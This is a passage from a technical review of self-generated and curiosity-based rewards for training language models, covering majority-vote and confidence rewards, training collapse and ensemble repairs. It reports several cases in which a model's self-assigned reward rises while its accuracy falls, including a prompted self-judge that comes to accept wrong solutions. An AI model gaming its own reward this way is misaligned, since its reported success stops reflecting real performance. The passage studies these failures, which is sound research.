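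Over three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven sets of math problems rose from 42.6% to about 49%. Training on problems from an untrained proposer raised it to only 45.0%, so the reward for split votes helped. The vote became less reliable as the problems got harder. GPT-4o, used in place of an answer key, agreed with 79% of the majority answers after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. With Gemini as the checker, agreement fell from 71% to 49%.

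Using one model for both roles made this worse. The accuracy of the majority answers, as judged by Gemini, fell from 63% to 33% over three rounds, and the model's math score peaked after one round instead of three. Huang, Yu and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote itself.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model also plays both roles, but a program runs the code in the tasks, rejects invalid tasks and checks the answers. A badly posed task therefore cannot earn reward just because the model is unsure about it. In the R-Zero paper's own comparison, Absolute Zero still scored 1 to 3.5 points lower than R-Zero on math with all four models tested. However, R-Zero practises on math and Absolute Zero on code, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check.

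Other designs fall in between. The proposer in *Agent0* (2025) earns reward for the solver's uncertainty and for how often the solver uses a tool. The tool brings in outside information, but this part of the reward depends on the number of calls, not on whether the solver learned from them. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) replaces one solver's uncertainty with disagreement among several solvers. The reward then no longer depends on a single model, but an ambiguous problem could still make the solvers disagree.

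### Success and surprise in a text world

*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem of choosing what to practise, but its environment signals whether each attempt succeeded. The agent, a small language model, acts in a text world where it can pick up objects, water plants and feed animals. It chooses among 25,000 goals, 80% of which are impossible, such as growing a lion when there is no water in the scene.

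A second copy of the model learns to predict the agent's chance of success at each goal. The agent favors goals where this prediction has recently changed, which is a form of learning progress. An impossible goal never produces a success, so the prediction settles near zero and the agent has little reason to return. A proposer rewarded for split votes gets no such signal that a problem is unanswerable.

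Among methods that did not use expert-made groups of goals, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. Because its predictor processes language, it could also make predictions for goals it had not seen. Its average error on these was 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. MAGELLAN uses the self-computed signal only to choose which goals to practise. The reward that trains the agent to reach them comes from the environment.

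Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, reward surprise at the world directly. Their system has three parts, which the paper calls the Statistician, the Scientist and the Experimenter:

- The Statistician is a language model that reads the current state, an action and a list of hypotheses, and gives a probability to each possible next state.
- The Scientist is a language model that rewrites the hypotheses and tends to keep versions that make the observed results more probable.
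- The Experimenter is a small network that chooses the actions. Its reward is −log P(next state | state, action, hypotheses).

This is Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward with a language model as the world model. Learning changes the hypotheses but does not change the language model's weights. Without hypotheses, the true result of watering a seed was never among the three outcomes the Statistician rated most likely. After training with the surprise reward, it was among them 74% of the time, compared with 18% when the Experimenter acted at random. For growing a large animal, which takes two grown plants, the figures were 29% and 4%. Results varied widely between runs.

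A reward for learning progress did much worse, scoring 3% for plants and 0% for large animals. Progress measured on single events was too noisy, and the Experimenter spent most of its time walking from object to object. Levy and colleagues point out that their environment favored the surprise reward. More complicated events had longer descriptions, which were harder for a language model to predict, so the surprise reward steered the Experimenter toward the events that mattered.

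A reward based on an outside observation therefore doesn't necessarily measure ignorance about the world, since some of the surprise can come from the wording. When the team changed how the environment phrased its observations, the hypotheses no longer helped predict any kind of growth. Many of them had copied examples from the old observations instead of stating a general rule.

### Changes of belief after an experiment

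*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to scientific data. The system gets a dataset and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis and generates several answers on whether it is true. It then writes and runs code to test the hypothesis on the data, and generates new answers given the results. The reward is 1 if the model's average belief in the hypothesis crosses 50%, and 0 otherwise.

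Suppose the model outputs "true" in eight of ten answers before the test and in none of ten afterward. The method starts with one imaginary vote for each side, so the first ten answers give a belief of 9/12, or 75%. Adding the later ten lowers it to 9/22, or 41%, so the result counts as a surprise. The method uses the reward to guide a search through related hypotheses, not to train the model.

The researchers ran the same search with other rewards, including one based on asking the model whether it found the hypothesis surprising. People with graduate training in science or engineering then rated the results. Of the hypotheses found by rewarding a change of belief, 67% surprised them, compared with 11% of those found by rewarding the model's reported surprise. This is the most direct evidence here that a reward improves when it depends on the world. But the raters found the two sets about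 equally interesting and useful.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that AutoDiscovery measures the model's initial belief without showing it earlier findings, a weakness that Amayuelas and colleagues do not mention when they cite the system as a good example. If one experiment overturns a belief, a slight variation on the same hypothesis can count as a surprise again. When Agarwal and colleagues first showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results, the number of surprises fell by about 37%. The original reward thus depends on the world but barely meets the second condition, since the belief it measures isn't updated with the search's findings.

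Correcting the reward alone barely changed how many hypotheses the search found that were still surprising in light of earlier results. The number rose by 31% only after the team also made the system skip hypotheses that earlier findings were already relevant to and prefer those least like what it had tested.

### Reasoning that helps predict real text

Ordinary text can also serve as an outside check. A model reads the start of a passage, writes some reasoning, and then assigns a probability to the continuation that the author actually wrote. One way to reward the reasoning is

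log P(continuation | passage, reasoning) − log P(continuation | passage).

If the reasoning raises the probability of the next line of a proof from 0.1 to 0.4, the reward is 1.39. If it lowers the probability, the reward is negative. Both probabilities come from the model, but the model cannot change what the author wrote. If both are computed with the weights being trained, however, the reward can rise because the model has become worse at predicting the line without reasoning. It is therefore safer to compute the baseline, the probability without reasoning, with a frozen copy of the model.

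This reward doesn't meet the paper's first condition, because a finished text does not respond to anything the model does. It also rewards the model for predicting an author's mistakes. It shows that a reward can have an outside check without being a curiosity reward, which matters if the aim is to keep the reward reliable rather than to classify it.

### What would settle the dispute

Amayuelas and colleagues largely agree that output-based bonuses work, whatever the bonuses are called. They accept that varied output makes systems more robust, helps them escape dead ends and widens the search for hypotheses. But they argue that sampling more broadly from a fixed distribution hardly changes what the agent knows about its environment.

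How much this matters depends on what the model is missing. In a math problem with an answer key, the model may already be able to write the solution and only needs to try it, so a bonus for unfamiliar answers is a sensible way to search. But the model doesn't already contain information about the properties of a new material, and writing more varied text won't reveal them without an experiment.

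Whether a particular agent is curious in the paper's sense is a question that experiments can answer. Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test for each of the first four conditions:

- **Prediction.** The agent predicts the outcome of an action before taking it, and the experimenter scores the prediction against what happens.
- **Updating.** After a controlled set of observations, the agent's error on new cases falls by more than that of a control agent that did not see them.
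- **Choice.** Among actions about equally useful for its task, the agent prefers the more informative one, and stops doing so when the experimenter removes the curiosity signal.
- **Retention.** The agent's predictions stay accurate after its context is cleared, but not if its saved notes or other stored state are erased too.

A language model might do well on the prediction test using only what it learned in pretraining, so the updating test needs a control. Passing all four tests would show that a system behaves as the conditions require, but not which part of the system makes the predictions.

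*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how five language models and 175 people chose their own goals in a potion-brewing game. Players chose which of six potions to attempt and had to discover the recipes. People gradually explored and learned, while most of the models either kept making one potion they had solved or performed poorly. These were mostly general-purpose models from 2025 with no curiosity reward, so the result describes their default behavior and not what such a reward could produce.

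The four tests also do not show which reward trains a better model. Finding out would take an experiment like AutoDiscovery's that keeps the model, tasks and computing budget the same and changes only what the reward is checked against. If the difference depends on what the model is missing, a capped bonus for surprising text should do as well as a reward checked against the world on problems the model can already solve occasionally, and worse on problems whose answers depend on facts it has not observed.

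## Whether the reward fades or runs away as training goes on

A prediction-error reward for a learnable event fades as the agent learns. If the error starts at 1 and halves with every visit, the agent soon gains more by going elsewhere. A confidence reward grows with training, because each update makes the highest-reward answers more probable, and more probable answers receive more reward.

The majority-vote reward is the easiest one to follow with numbers. Let p be the share of the model's attempts that end in the most common answer. If training maximizes the reward, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the current model, the share becomes

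p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

With β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e, which is about 2.72.

| Rounds of training | Prediction-error reward | Majority answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.97 |

The share is also the average reward, since every attempt that matches the majority earns 1. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so the numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong. The two columns differ because the world model's predictions approach a fixed observation, while the majority vote changes as the language model changes.

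The last column assumes that training fully optimizes each round and always penalizes distance from the latest model. Real training takes a small step per round, so the share climbs more slowly. *SIMIT* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, points out that with a fixed reference model, repeating the exact optimization gives the same result as the first time. The share would then stop at 0.64, and a correct answer that started at 0.30 would fall to 0.18 and stay there.

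Neither pattern is universal. The error reward for a coin toss never fades, and the majority-vote reward can't grow past 1. Under group relative policy optimization, the updates on a problem stop once all the attempts agree. Both learners can therefore stop learning from their reward. This happens to the curious agent when it predicts the world correctly, and to the voting model when its attempts all give the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

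### Other ways to reward confidence

He and colleagues study rewards of this kind for math problems with definite answers. Besides the majority vote and the average log-probability, they test three that use the model's probabilities directly:

self-certainty = average over tokens of KL(U ‖ π)

negative entropy = −(average over tokens of H(π))

probability = π(y₁) × π(y₂) × … × π(y_T)

Here π is the model's distribution over the next token, U gives every token the same probability, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer. If the vocabulary has two tokens, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, self-certainty is 0.51 and negative entropy is −0.33. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, self-certainty rises to 1.61 and negative entropy to −0.06. Negative entropy can't rise above zero, but self-certainty has no upper limit.

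He and colleagues argue that all five rewards lead to sharpening toward answers the model already favored.

### Convergence on the first favorite

Their main theorem covers the majority vote on a single problem. It assumes that the majority answer is the same in every round and that each update moves that answer's share at least some minimum fraction of the way to its fully optimized value. The majority answer's share then converges to 1. With full optimization, the remaining gap is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round, which is about 0.37 when β = 1. The trained model always ends with the original majority answer, though it can still vary the reasoning that leads there, in the same proportions as the starting model.

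These assumptions already imply much of the conclusion, so the researchers checked them by training on each of four problems for 50 steps. The majority answers started with shares between 7% and 15% and ended between 98.5% and 99.8%, and none of them lost its lead. But each vote in this test had 1,024 attempts, while ordinary training uses about eight, and smaller votes are noisier. If two answers have true shares of 60% and 40%, a vote of three attempts picks the less common one 35% of the time. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that an even split between two answers is unstable, because a lead on either side tends to grow. Chance results in a few early votes could therefore decide which answer wins.

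For the other rewards, He and colleagues only sketch a proof. The sketch assumes that a more likely answer always earns a higher reward, which isn't true of the average log-probability when answers differ in length. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.5 per token has a total probability of 0.25 and earns −0.69. A ten-token answer with 0.8 per token has a total probability of 0.11 but earns −0.22. The sketch also leaves out self-certainty, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were, not whether it chose the most likely token.

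The theorem describes almost the same process as the more hopeful guarantee from Fu and colleagues, but the two define success differently. Fu and colleagues require only that the model's most probable answer have a probability above one half. The majority answer in the table above would pass this test after one round. He and colleagues compare the most probable answer with an answer key, so the same rise in probability counts as a success if that answer is right and a failure if it is wrong. The hopeful conclusion also requires the model's most probable answers to be mostly correct, which neither proof establishes.

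### The rise and fall of Qwen3-1.7B-Base

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, and about 17,000 math problems. One copy trained on the majority vote of eight attempts per problem, and another on the answer key. The researchers tested both on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, the majority-vote copy did as well as the answer-key copy, and sometimes better. Later it went through what researchers call collapse, in which its majority-vote reward kept rising while its test scores and the accuracy of the rewards fell.

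He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing the settings. Surprisingly, the model was less stable with more attempts per problem. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts and within 220 with 16, but remained stable for a full pass through the problems with eight or fewer. A larger vote identifies the model's favorite answer more reliably, so each update pushes more consistently in the same direction. With very small batches, most updates used rewards from an older version of the model, and the model collapsed within 20 steps. A penalty for moving away from the reference model delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

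They then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer, but the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems. The five rewards failed in different ways.

| Reward | How training went wrong |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability of the whole answer | Answers became too short |
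| Average log-probability | The model repeated itself |
| Negative entropy | The model repeated itself |

The arithmetic of the rewards explains the last three rows. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.00003, so a reward based on the whole answer's probability favors stopping early. Averaging over tokens removes the penalty for length. A phrase that the model has written several times is easy to predict, so repeating it raises the score.

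He et al. conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind, but their evidence supports a slightly weaker claim. Most of the tuning runs lasted a single pass, and self-certainty stayed stable in several of them, although it also produced little improvement. The long run is stronger evidence against the majority vote than against these rewards as a whole.

### Collapse as a measurement

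Some models collapse much sooner than others. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a similar Qwen model first trained on worked solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Larger models did worse than smaller ones in the same family, which casts doubt on the hope that bigger models will benefit more from rewarding themselves. Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed well before the 1.7B version.

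The Model Collapse Step measures these differences as the training step at which the accuracy of the majority-vote rewards drops below 1%. The researchers compared seven models from three families, using settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, and the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Those that collapsed later also tended to improve more when trained with an answer key instead. A developer choosing a model for ordinary reinforcement learning could run this short test first, since it took 1.19 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training.

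He and colleagues add that the test requires no correct answers. But they define a reward's accuracy by comparing it with the correct reward, so a developer without an answer key would not know when a model had crossed the threshold.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see what sharpening does to individual answers, He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 math problems separately, using the average log-probability as the reward. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. On 22 problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether this answer was right. On the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

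In the two corrected cases, the attempt with the highest reward was usually right even though the token-by-token answer was wrong. The model already rated the right solution highly and only had to find it. Huang and colleagues give a similar example, in which the most likely first word leads away from the most likely complete answer.

A further test used six problems for which the attempt with the highest reward was mostly wrong. Training on any one of them reinforced its error, yet the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong. It had also corrected these two when trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to fix. The researchers also trained the model on 32 problems chosen because the initial majority vote was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority votes was correct, but scores on two of the competition sets still improved.

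Another result is harder to explain as sharpening alone. If training only pushed the model toward its original majority answer on each problem, the trained model could never beat the starting model's majority vote. He et al. trained models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, without the answers, and tested them on the same problems. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% with a majority vote over 1,024 attempts. After training, its single attempts averaged 68.1%. For the 1.5B version, the starting majority vote scored 37.3%, and single attempts after training averaged 48.9%. The majority answer on some problems must have changed from wrong to right, which the theorem's assumptions rule out.

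### Why more problems make collapse likelier

The theorem also doesn't explain why accuracy collapses. If a model's majority answer is right on six problems out of ten, sharpening its answers to each problem separately would leave it solving those six every time, which is normally better than its single-attempt accuracy before training. For accuracy to fall close to zero, training on some problems has to make its answers to others worse.

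The effect of training set size supports this. He and colleagues trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps. Training was stable with 32 and 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds each, and the runs with 32 problems never collapsed while those with 512 always did. Training directly on the 40 problems of a competition set was also stable. The model trained on 512 problems moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32. The researchers think that a model can memorize a few answers with small, local changes but has to change its general behavior when trained on hundreds of problems.

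Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, gives a more precise explanation. Some of a model's parameters affect the answer to a single problem, and others affect all answers at once, for example through a general preference for small numbers. In Ding's simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and the log-odds between them on problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv.

The parameter u_i belongs to problem i, v is shared by all the problems, and λ measures how strongly v affects each one. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training, but every problem contributes to v. If half the problems favor each answer, their contributions to v cancel out on average, but random variation in the samples still pushes v slightly toward one answer. As long as the model is undecided on most problems, this push changes some of the votes, the changed votes push v further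 in the same direction, and eventually every problem gets the same answer. The push is less likely to change the votes on problems where the model is already confident. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model becomes confident on the individual problems before v grows too large. Adding problems slows the growth of that confidence but not the growth of v.

The critical number of problems is roughly

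N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial nudge, F(a) is the speed at which a problem with starting log-odds a sharpens, and F* is the highest speed possible. For votes of three attempts, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the favored answer. Take λ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 for illustration. If the favored answers start at 62%, collapse begins at about 900 problems. If they start at 73%, it takes about 8,000. Above 79%, the model never collapses in this way, however many problems there are.

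Ding tested the idea on a small neural network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. The formula ranked the network's runs by risk reasonably well but underestimated how often they would collapse. A bonus for giving varied answers across a batch of problems stopped the network from settling on one answer, but a different shared change then took over and accuracy still got worse.

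Fixed votes can also ruin a model. In one extreme test, He and colleagues took votes from the starting model on 1,024 problems and kept them fixed through 1,024 small updates. By the end, the model's answers matched all of the votes, and its accuracy on the three competition sets had fallen to zero.

### Early gains from better formatting

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, had found a similar rise and fall with self-certainty, negative entropy and average log-probability. They use an approximation for how an update changes entropy:

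change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log π(y), A(y)).

Here η is the learning rate, Cov is the covariance, and A(y) is the reward for answer y minus the average reward. If more likely answers tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. The paper proves that all three rewards reduce entropy, but for two of them the proof covers only a simplified model in which each possible answer has its own adjustable parameter.

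In the experiments, most models improved for about 20 steps and then declined. Zhang and colleagues checked Qwen2.5-3B's answers to 500 math problems and counted how many were correct and how many also had the format the grader required.

| Training step | Correct answers | Correct and properly formatted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 291 | 260 |
| 20 | 289 | 288 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The model's score rose in the first 20 steps because it learned to put its answer in a box. It solved no more problems during those steps, and fewer after them. (The paper's text gives 235 as the last number of correct answers, but its breakdown lists that as the number of wrong ones.) Better formatting might also explain part of the improvement that He and colleagues saw after training on wrong majority answers, since a model can learn the right format from a wrong answer.

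An instruction-tuned version of the same model had little left to learn about formatting, and its accuracy fell from 63.6% to 49.6% over 80 steps of self-certainty training. Zhang and colleagues then blended the weights of the two versions in various proportions. The blends improved a good deal if their starting entropy was high, but hardly improved if it was low. This fits with He and colleagues' finding that high-entropy models collapse sooner. A high-entropy model has more to gain from becoming more certain, but in Ding's model it is also easier to push toward giving the same answer to every question.

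Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 during self-certainty training. The explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well. The frequency of these words was 0.044 at both step 20 and step 80, but the model's accuracy on the 500 problems fell from 57.1% to 52.2% between those steps.

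One model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math, did not decline. With self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to 67.0% in 80 steps and was still rising, though 80 steps is a short run. The model had already trained on a large amount of mathematics, so this is the result one would expect if rewarding confidence helps a model whose most likely answers are usually right.

### Comparing confidence more carefully

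Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report an especially clear collapse in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. Between steps 30 and 80 of training on self-certainty, Qwen3-1.7B's average reward rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on held-out math problems fell from 73.43% to zero.

They also construct an example of how this can happen. The first word of an answer can be B, C or W, and only C is correct. The model is least certain of its second word after B, more certain after C, and most certain after W. A single parameter θ controls the first word, and self-certainty training steadily increases it.

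| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 25% | 73% |

Accuracy rises and then falls, although the reward never changes direction. The answer that ends up most common started at 1%, so this differs from the case He and colleagues describe, in which training amplifies an early favorite. Self-certainty can favor a rare answer if the model predicts its continuation with high confidence.

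Lu and colleagues suspect that a single average hides too much, because a few very confident tokens can make up for many uncertain ones. Their method therefore compares answers in several places:

1. Sort the self-certainty scores of an answer's tokens from highest to lowest, and take the average in each of ten windows of 100 tokens spread along the list.
2. Compare the answer with each other answer to the same problem. It wins a comparison if its average is higher in at least eight windows.
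3. Give the answer a reward of 1 if it wins at least three quarters of its comparisons, and 0 otherwise.
4. Leave out answers shorter than 550 tokens, and skip the problem if all the remaining answers get the same reward.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 sets of math and science questions. Lu and colleagues used the best checkpoint from training for self-certainty and the answer key, but the results at the end of training for their own method.

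| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Selective method | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The method outperformed training with the answer key on both Qwen models, which suggests that answer-key training could have improved them further had the run been longer. The comparisons and filters seem to matter more than the use of 0 and 1 as rewards. When the team simply gave a reward of 1 to the two answers with the highest average self-certainty, accuracy on held-out problems reached 75.9% and then dropped to 6.1%.

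The repair slows the decline but may not stop it. Accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end. The run lasted only 115 steps, whereas the most stable setup tested by He and colleagues took about 1,000 to collapse. Lu and colleagues offer no proof of stability, and their largest model had 3 billion parameters. The reward still depends only on the model's own probabilities, so an error that makes the model confident in all ten windows would still be rewarded.

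*Know When to Explore* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses an answer key to decide whether confident or uncertain answers earn a bonus. Uncertain answers earn it on problems the model fails in more than 40% of its attempts, and confident answers earn it on problems the model fails less often. The main reward still comes from the key. Adding the bonus to ordinary training of Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 1.3 points on the 2025 AIME. Confidence can still reinforce itself, but only on problems the model mostly gets right.

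### Whether a prompted judge runs away too

He et al. explicitly exclude methods like that of Yuan et al., in which a model reads its own answer and writes a grade. The theorem of He et al. doesn't directly apply to these methods because it requires a reward that favors whatever the model already writes most often. A model prompted to grade answers can give a rare answer a higher grade, and training would then move the model away from its most common answer.

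A judge's reward can reinforce itself only if training on an answer also raises the grade the model later gives to similar answers. This could happen because the model uses the same weights to write and grade. The average grade in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* rose toward the maximum, but that team trained the judge as well as the writer. The original loop had only two rounds of self-graded training, too few to reveal a slow decline.

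He and colleagues ran one experiment with a prompted judge, on the number puzzle Countdown. The model wrote a solution and then checked it with a separate prompt, and its verdict was the reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that it would accept. Their accuracy then recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true success rate kept rising. Training on the average log-probability did much worse. A version of Qwen3-1.7B that could already follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

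They class this as an external reward, arguing that a solution is much easier to check than to find. They also argue that external checks don't get worse as the model changes, which is true of a compiler but not necessarily of a language model that marks its own work. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B succeeded with one checking prompt and failed with another. Similarly, three of the four prompts failed for Simonds and colleagues. Countdown solutions are unusually easy to check, so the recovery after step 200 is weak evidence about a model that grades its own essays.

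## Whether the model's starting errors are corrected or strengthened

A learner's first predictions and answers are often wrong. A self-judging model checks its answers only against its own judgments, so its mistakes can easily persist through training. Observations can correct a curious agent's mistakes, but only in places it visits.

### False boredom in curious agents

Suppose the learnable room in the two-room example has a faulty display, which shows 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise. The display has a 59% chance of showing 1 on all of the first five visits. If it does, the world model's prediction rises to 0.98, and the error reward on the fifth visit is only 0.03, the same as in a room that always shows 1. The agent moves on with a model that still predicts the display will almost never show 0. A single 0 would produce an error of 0.98 and correct the model, but the agent has no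 reason to go back. This is false boredom, in which the reward fades before the agent has learned what there was to learn.

An agent can also misjudge a room it has never entered. It computes prediction error only after entering, so it has to choose between doors by estimating the reward behind each one. If every gray door so far has led to a dull room, the agent may skip the one gray door that leads to an interesting room.

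*First return, then explore* (2020) defines a related failure, *detachment*, as losing track of interesting areas to explore from. Each visit to a place lowers its reward, until the agent has no incentive to return, even if unexplored territory lies just beyond. If the agent has forgotten the route by then, it must find it again without the reward that first led it there.

Rewards for learning progress are more prone than rewards for prediction error to false boredom, in which the reward disappears while the model is still wrong. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a reward that compares the world model with an earlier version of itself. This reward vanishes once the model stops changing, which keeps the agent away from noise. But it also vanishes when the model is stuck on a wrong prediction, where a prediction-error reward would stay high.

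Occasional random actions offer some protection. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) notes that many exploration methods are designed to visit every state several times, on the assumption that the world is slightly random. Ten more visits to the faulty room would have a 65% chance of producing at least one 0. An experimenter can also test for false boredom by returning the agent to places it has abandoned and measuring its prediction error there.

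### The self-confirming loop

When a language model votes on its own answers, more attempts do not help in the same way, because every vote comes from the model that made the mistake. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a confident mistake earns a high reward, becomes more probable, and so earns a high reward again. The paper measures this loop in three ways, using an answer key that is not used in training.

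Take a group of G rollouts. Let r_i be the reward that rollout i receives in training, and r_i* the reward the answer key would give it, which is 1 or 0. *Reward noise* is the average distance between them:

noise = (1/G) × Σ |r_i − r_i*|.

*Coupling* measures how closely the reward follows the model's own opinion:

coupling = 1 − (1/G) × Σ |r_i − r̃_i|,

where r̃_i is the reward that the rollout would get if only the model that wrote it could vote. A model that trains on its own votes alone has a coupling of exactly 1.

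*Skew* shows whether the errors favor wrong answers:

skew = under-reward / over-reward − p / (1 − p).

Under-reward is the average amount by which rewards fall short of the answer key's, over-reward is the average amount by which they exceed it, and p is the share of correct rollouts. The last term is the expected ratio if errors affect right and wrong answers equally often. A negative skew means wrong answers get too much reward.

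Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and gives only two different answers. The table compares the noise in the majority-vote reward with the noise in a frequency reward, where each attempt's reward is the share of attempts that gave the same answer.

| The eight attempts | Noise, majority vote | Noise, frequency reward |
|---|---|---|
| Five wrong, three right | 1.0 | 0.625 |
| Five right, three wrong | 0 | 0.375 |

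In the first row, the majority vote gives 1 to the wrong answers and 0 to the right ones, so every reward is off by 1. The frequency reward gives 0.625 to the wrong answers and 0.375 to the right ones, so every reward is off by 0.625.

Group relative policy optimization removes the frequency reward's apparent safety advantage when the majority is wrong. After it rescales the rewards within the group, both are +0.77 for each wrong answer and −1.29 for each right one. The two rewards can lead to different updates only when the vote is tied or the attempts contain at least three different answers.

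Skew appears when we pool the two problems. The majority vote gives too little reward to three right answers and too much to five wrong ones, a ratio of 0.6. Half of the 16 attempts are right, so evenly spread errors would give a ratio of 1, and the skew is −0.4. If training then raises both majorities from five to seven, the skew falls to −0.86, although half of the attempts are still right.

### Which reward errors do the most harm

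To separate the three factors, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic problems, using rewards from the answer key that they deliberately corrupted. They varied the noise by flipping rewards at random, the skew by flipping one kind of reward more than the other, and the coupling by tying the rewards to the model's current predictions.

More noise in the rewards lowered the accuracy the model could reach, and enough of it made training collapse. With the total noise held constant, the model did worse when the errors favored wrong answers. Tan and colleagues explain that rewarding right answers too little only weakens the push toward them, while rewarding wrong answers too much pushes the model toward those answers. Noise that followed the model's own predictions helped when the majority answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Overall, it did considerably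 more harm than the same amount of unrelated noise.

In a second test, they trained on the majority vote and used the answer key to repair some of the rewards along the way.

| Rewards repaired | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Repairing half of the over-rewards helped more than repairing every under-reward. This comparison is harder to interpret than the first because the two repairs may fix different numbers of errors, since a wrong majority always produces at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards.

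The 96.0% is more surprising. Once all the over-rewards are repaired, every attempt at a problem gets a reward of 0 if the majority answer is wrong, so the model learns nothing from that problem. It learned only from problems where its majority answer was already right, yet it did about as well as a model trained on the full answer key, which reached 93.2% in a separate comparison. A self-judging model might not need the right answers to the problems it gets wrong if it could tell which problems to skip.

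### Rewards from an ensemble

Tan and colleagues try to identify such problems by having several copies of the model vote together. Their method, reinforcement learning with ensembled rewards (RLER), works as follows:

1. Make two or more copies of the model and assign each a different part of the training problems.
2. Have every copy attempt each problem, pool the attempts, and average the copies' answer shares. The answer with the largest average share is the ensemble's choice.
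3. Estimate the ensemble's confidence α in that choice from the answer shares and the token probabilities.
4. Reward each attempt with α × (majority-vote reward) + (1 − α) × (frequency reward), both based on the ensemble.
5. Train on a selection of the attempts, with fewer from the top answer when α is low.
6. At the end, merge the copies' weights into a single model.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 competition-style problems. The ensemble's two copies each made eight attempts per problem, and the single-model methods made 16, so the ensemble had no advantage from extra attempts. The table gives averages over six sets of math problems.

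| Source of reward | Accuracy per attempt | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| Model's prompted verdict | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Frequency | 27.1% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Ensemble | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Answer key | 38.9% | 55.5% |

The ensemble scored 2.2 percentage points (6.2% in relative terms) above the best self-rewarding method and 1.4 points (3.6%) below training on true answers. The ensemble did not restore the range of problems the model could solve, since the untrained model was still more likely to find the right answer at least once in eight attempts.

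The gap to training with the answer key was much wider on the synthetic arithmetic problems, where an ensemble of four reached 71.5%, the best single-model method reached 60.4%, and training with the answer key reached 93.2%. Tan and colleagues created these problems so that the model would not have seen them in pretraining, which makes them the cleaner test of whether the method corrects errors.

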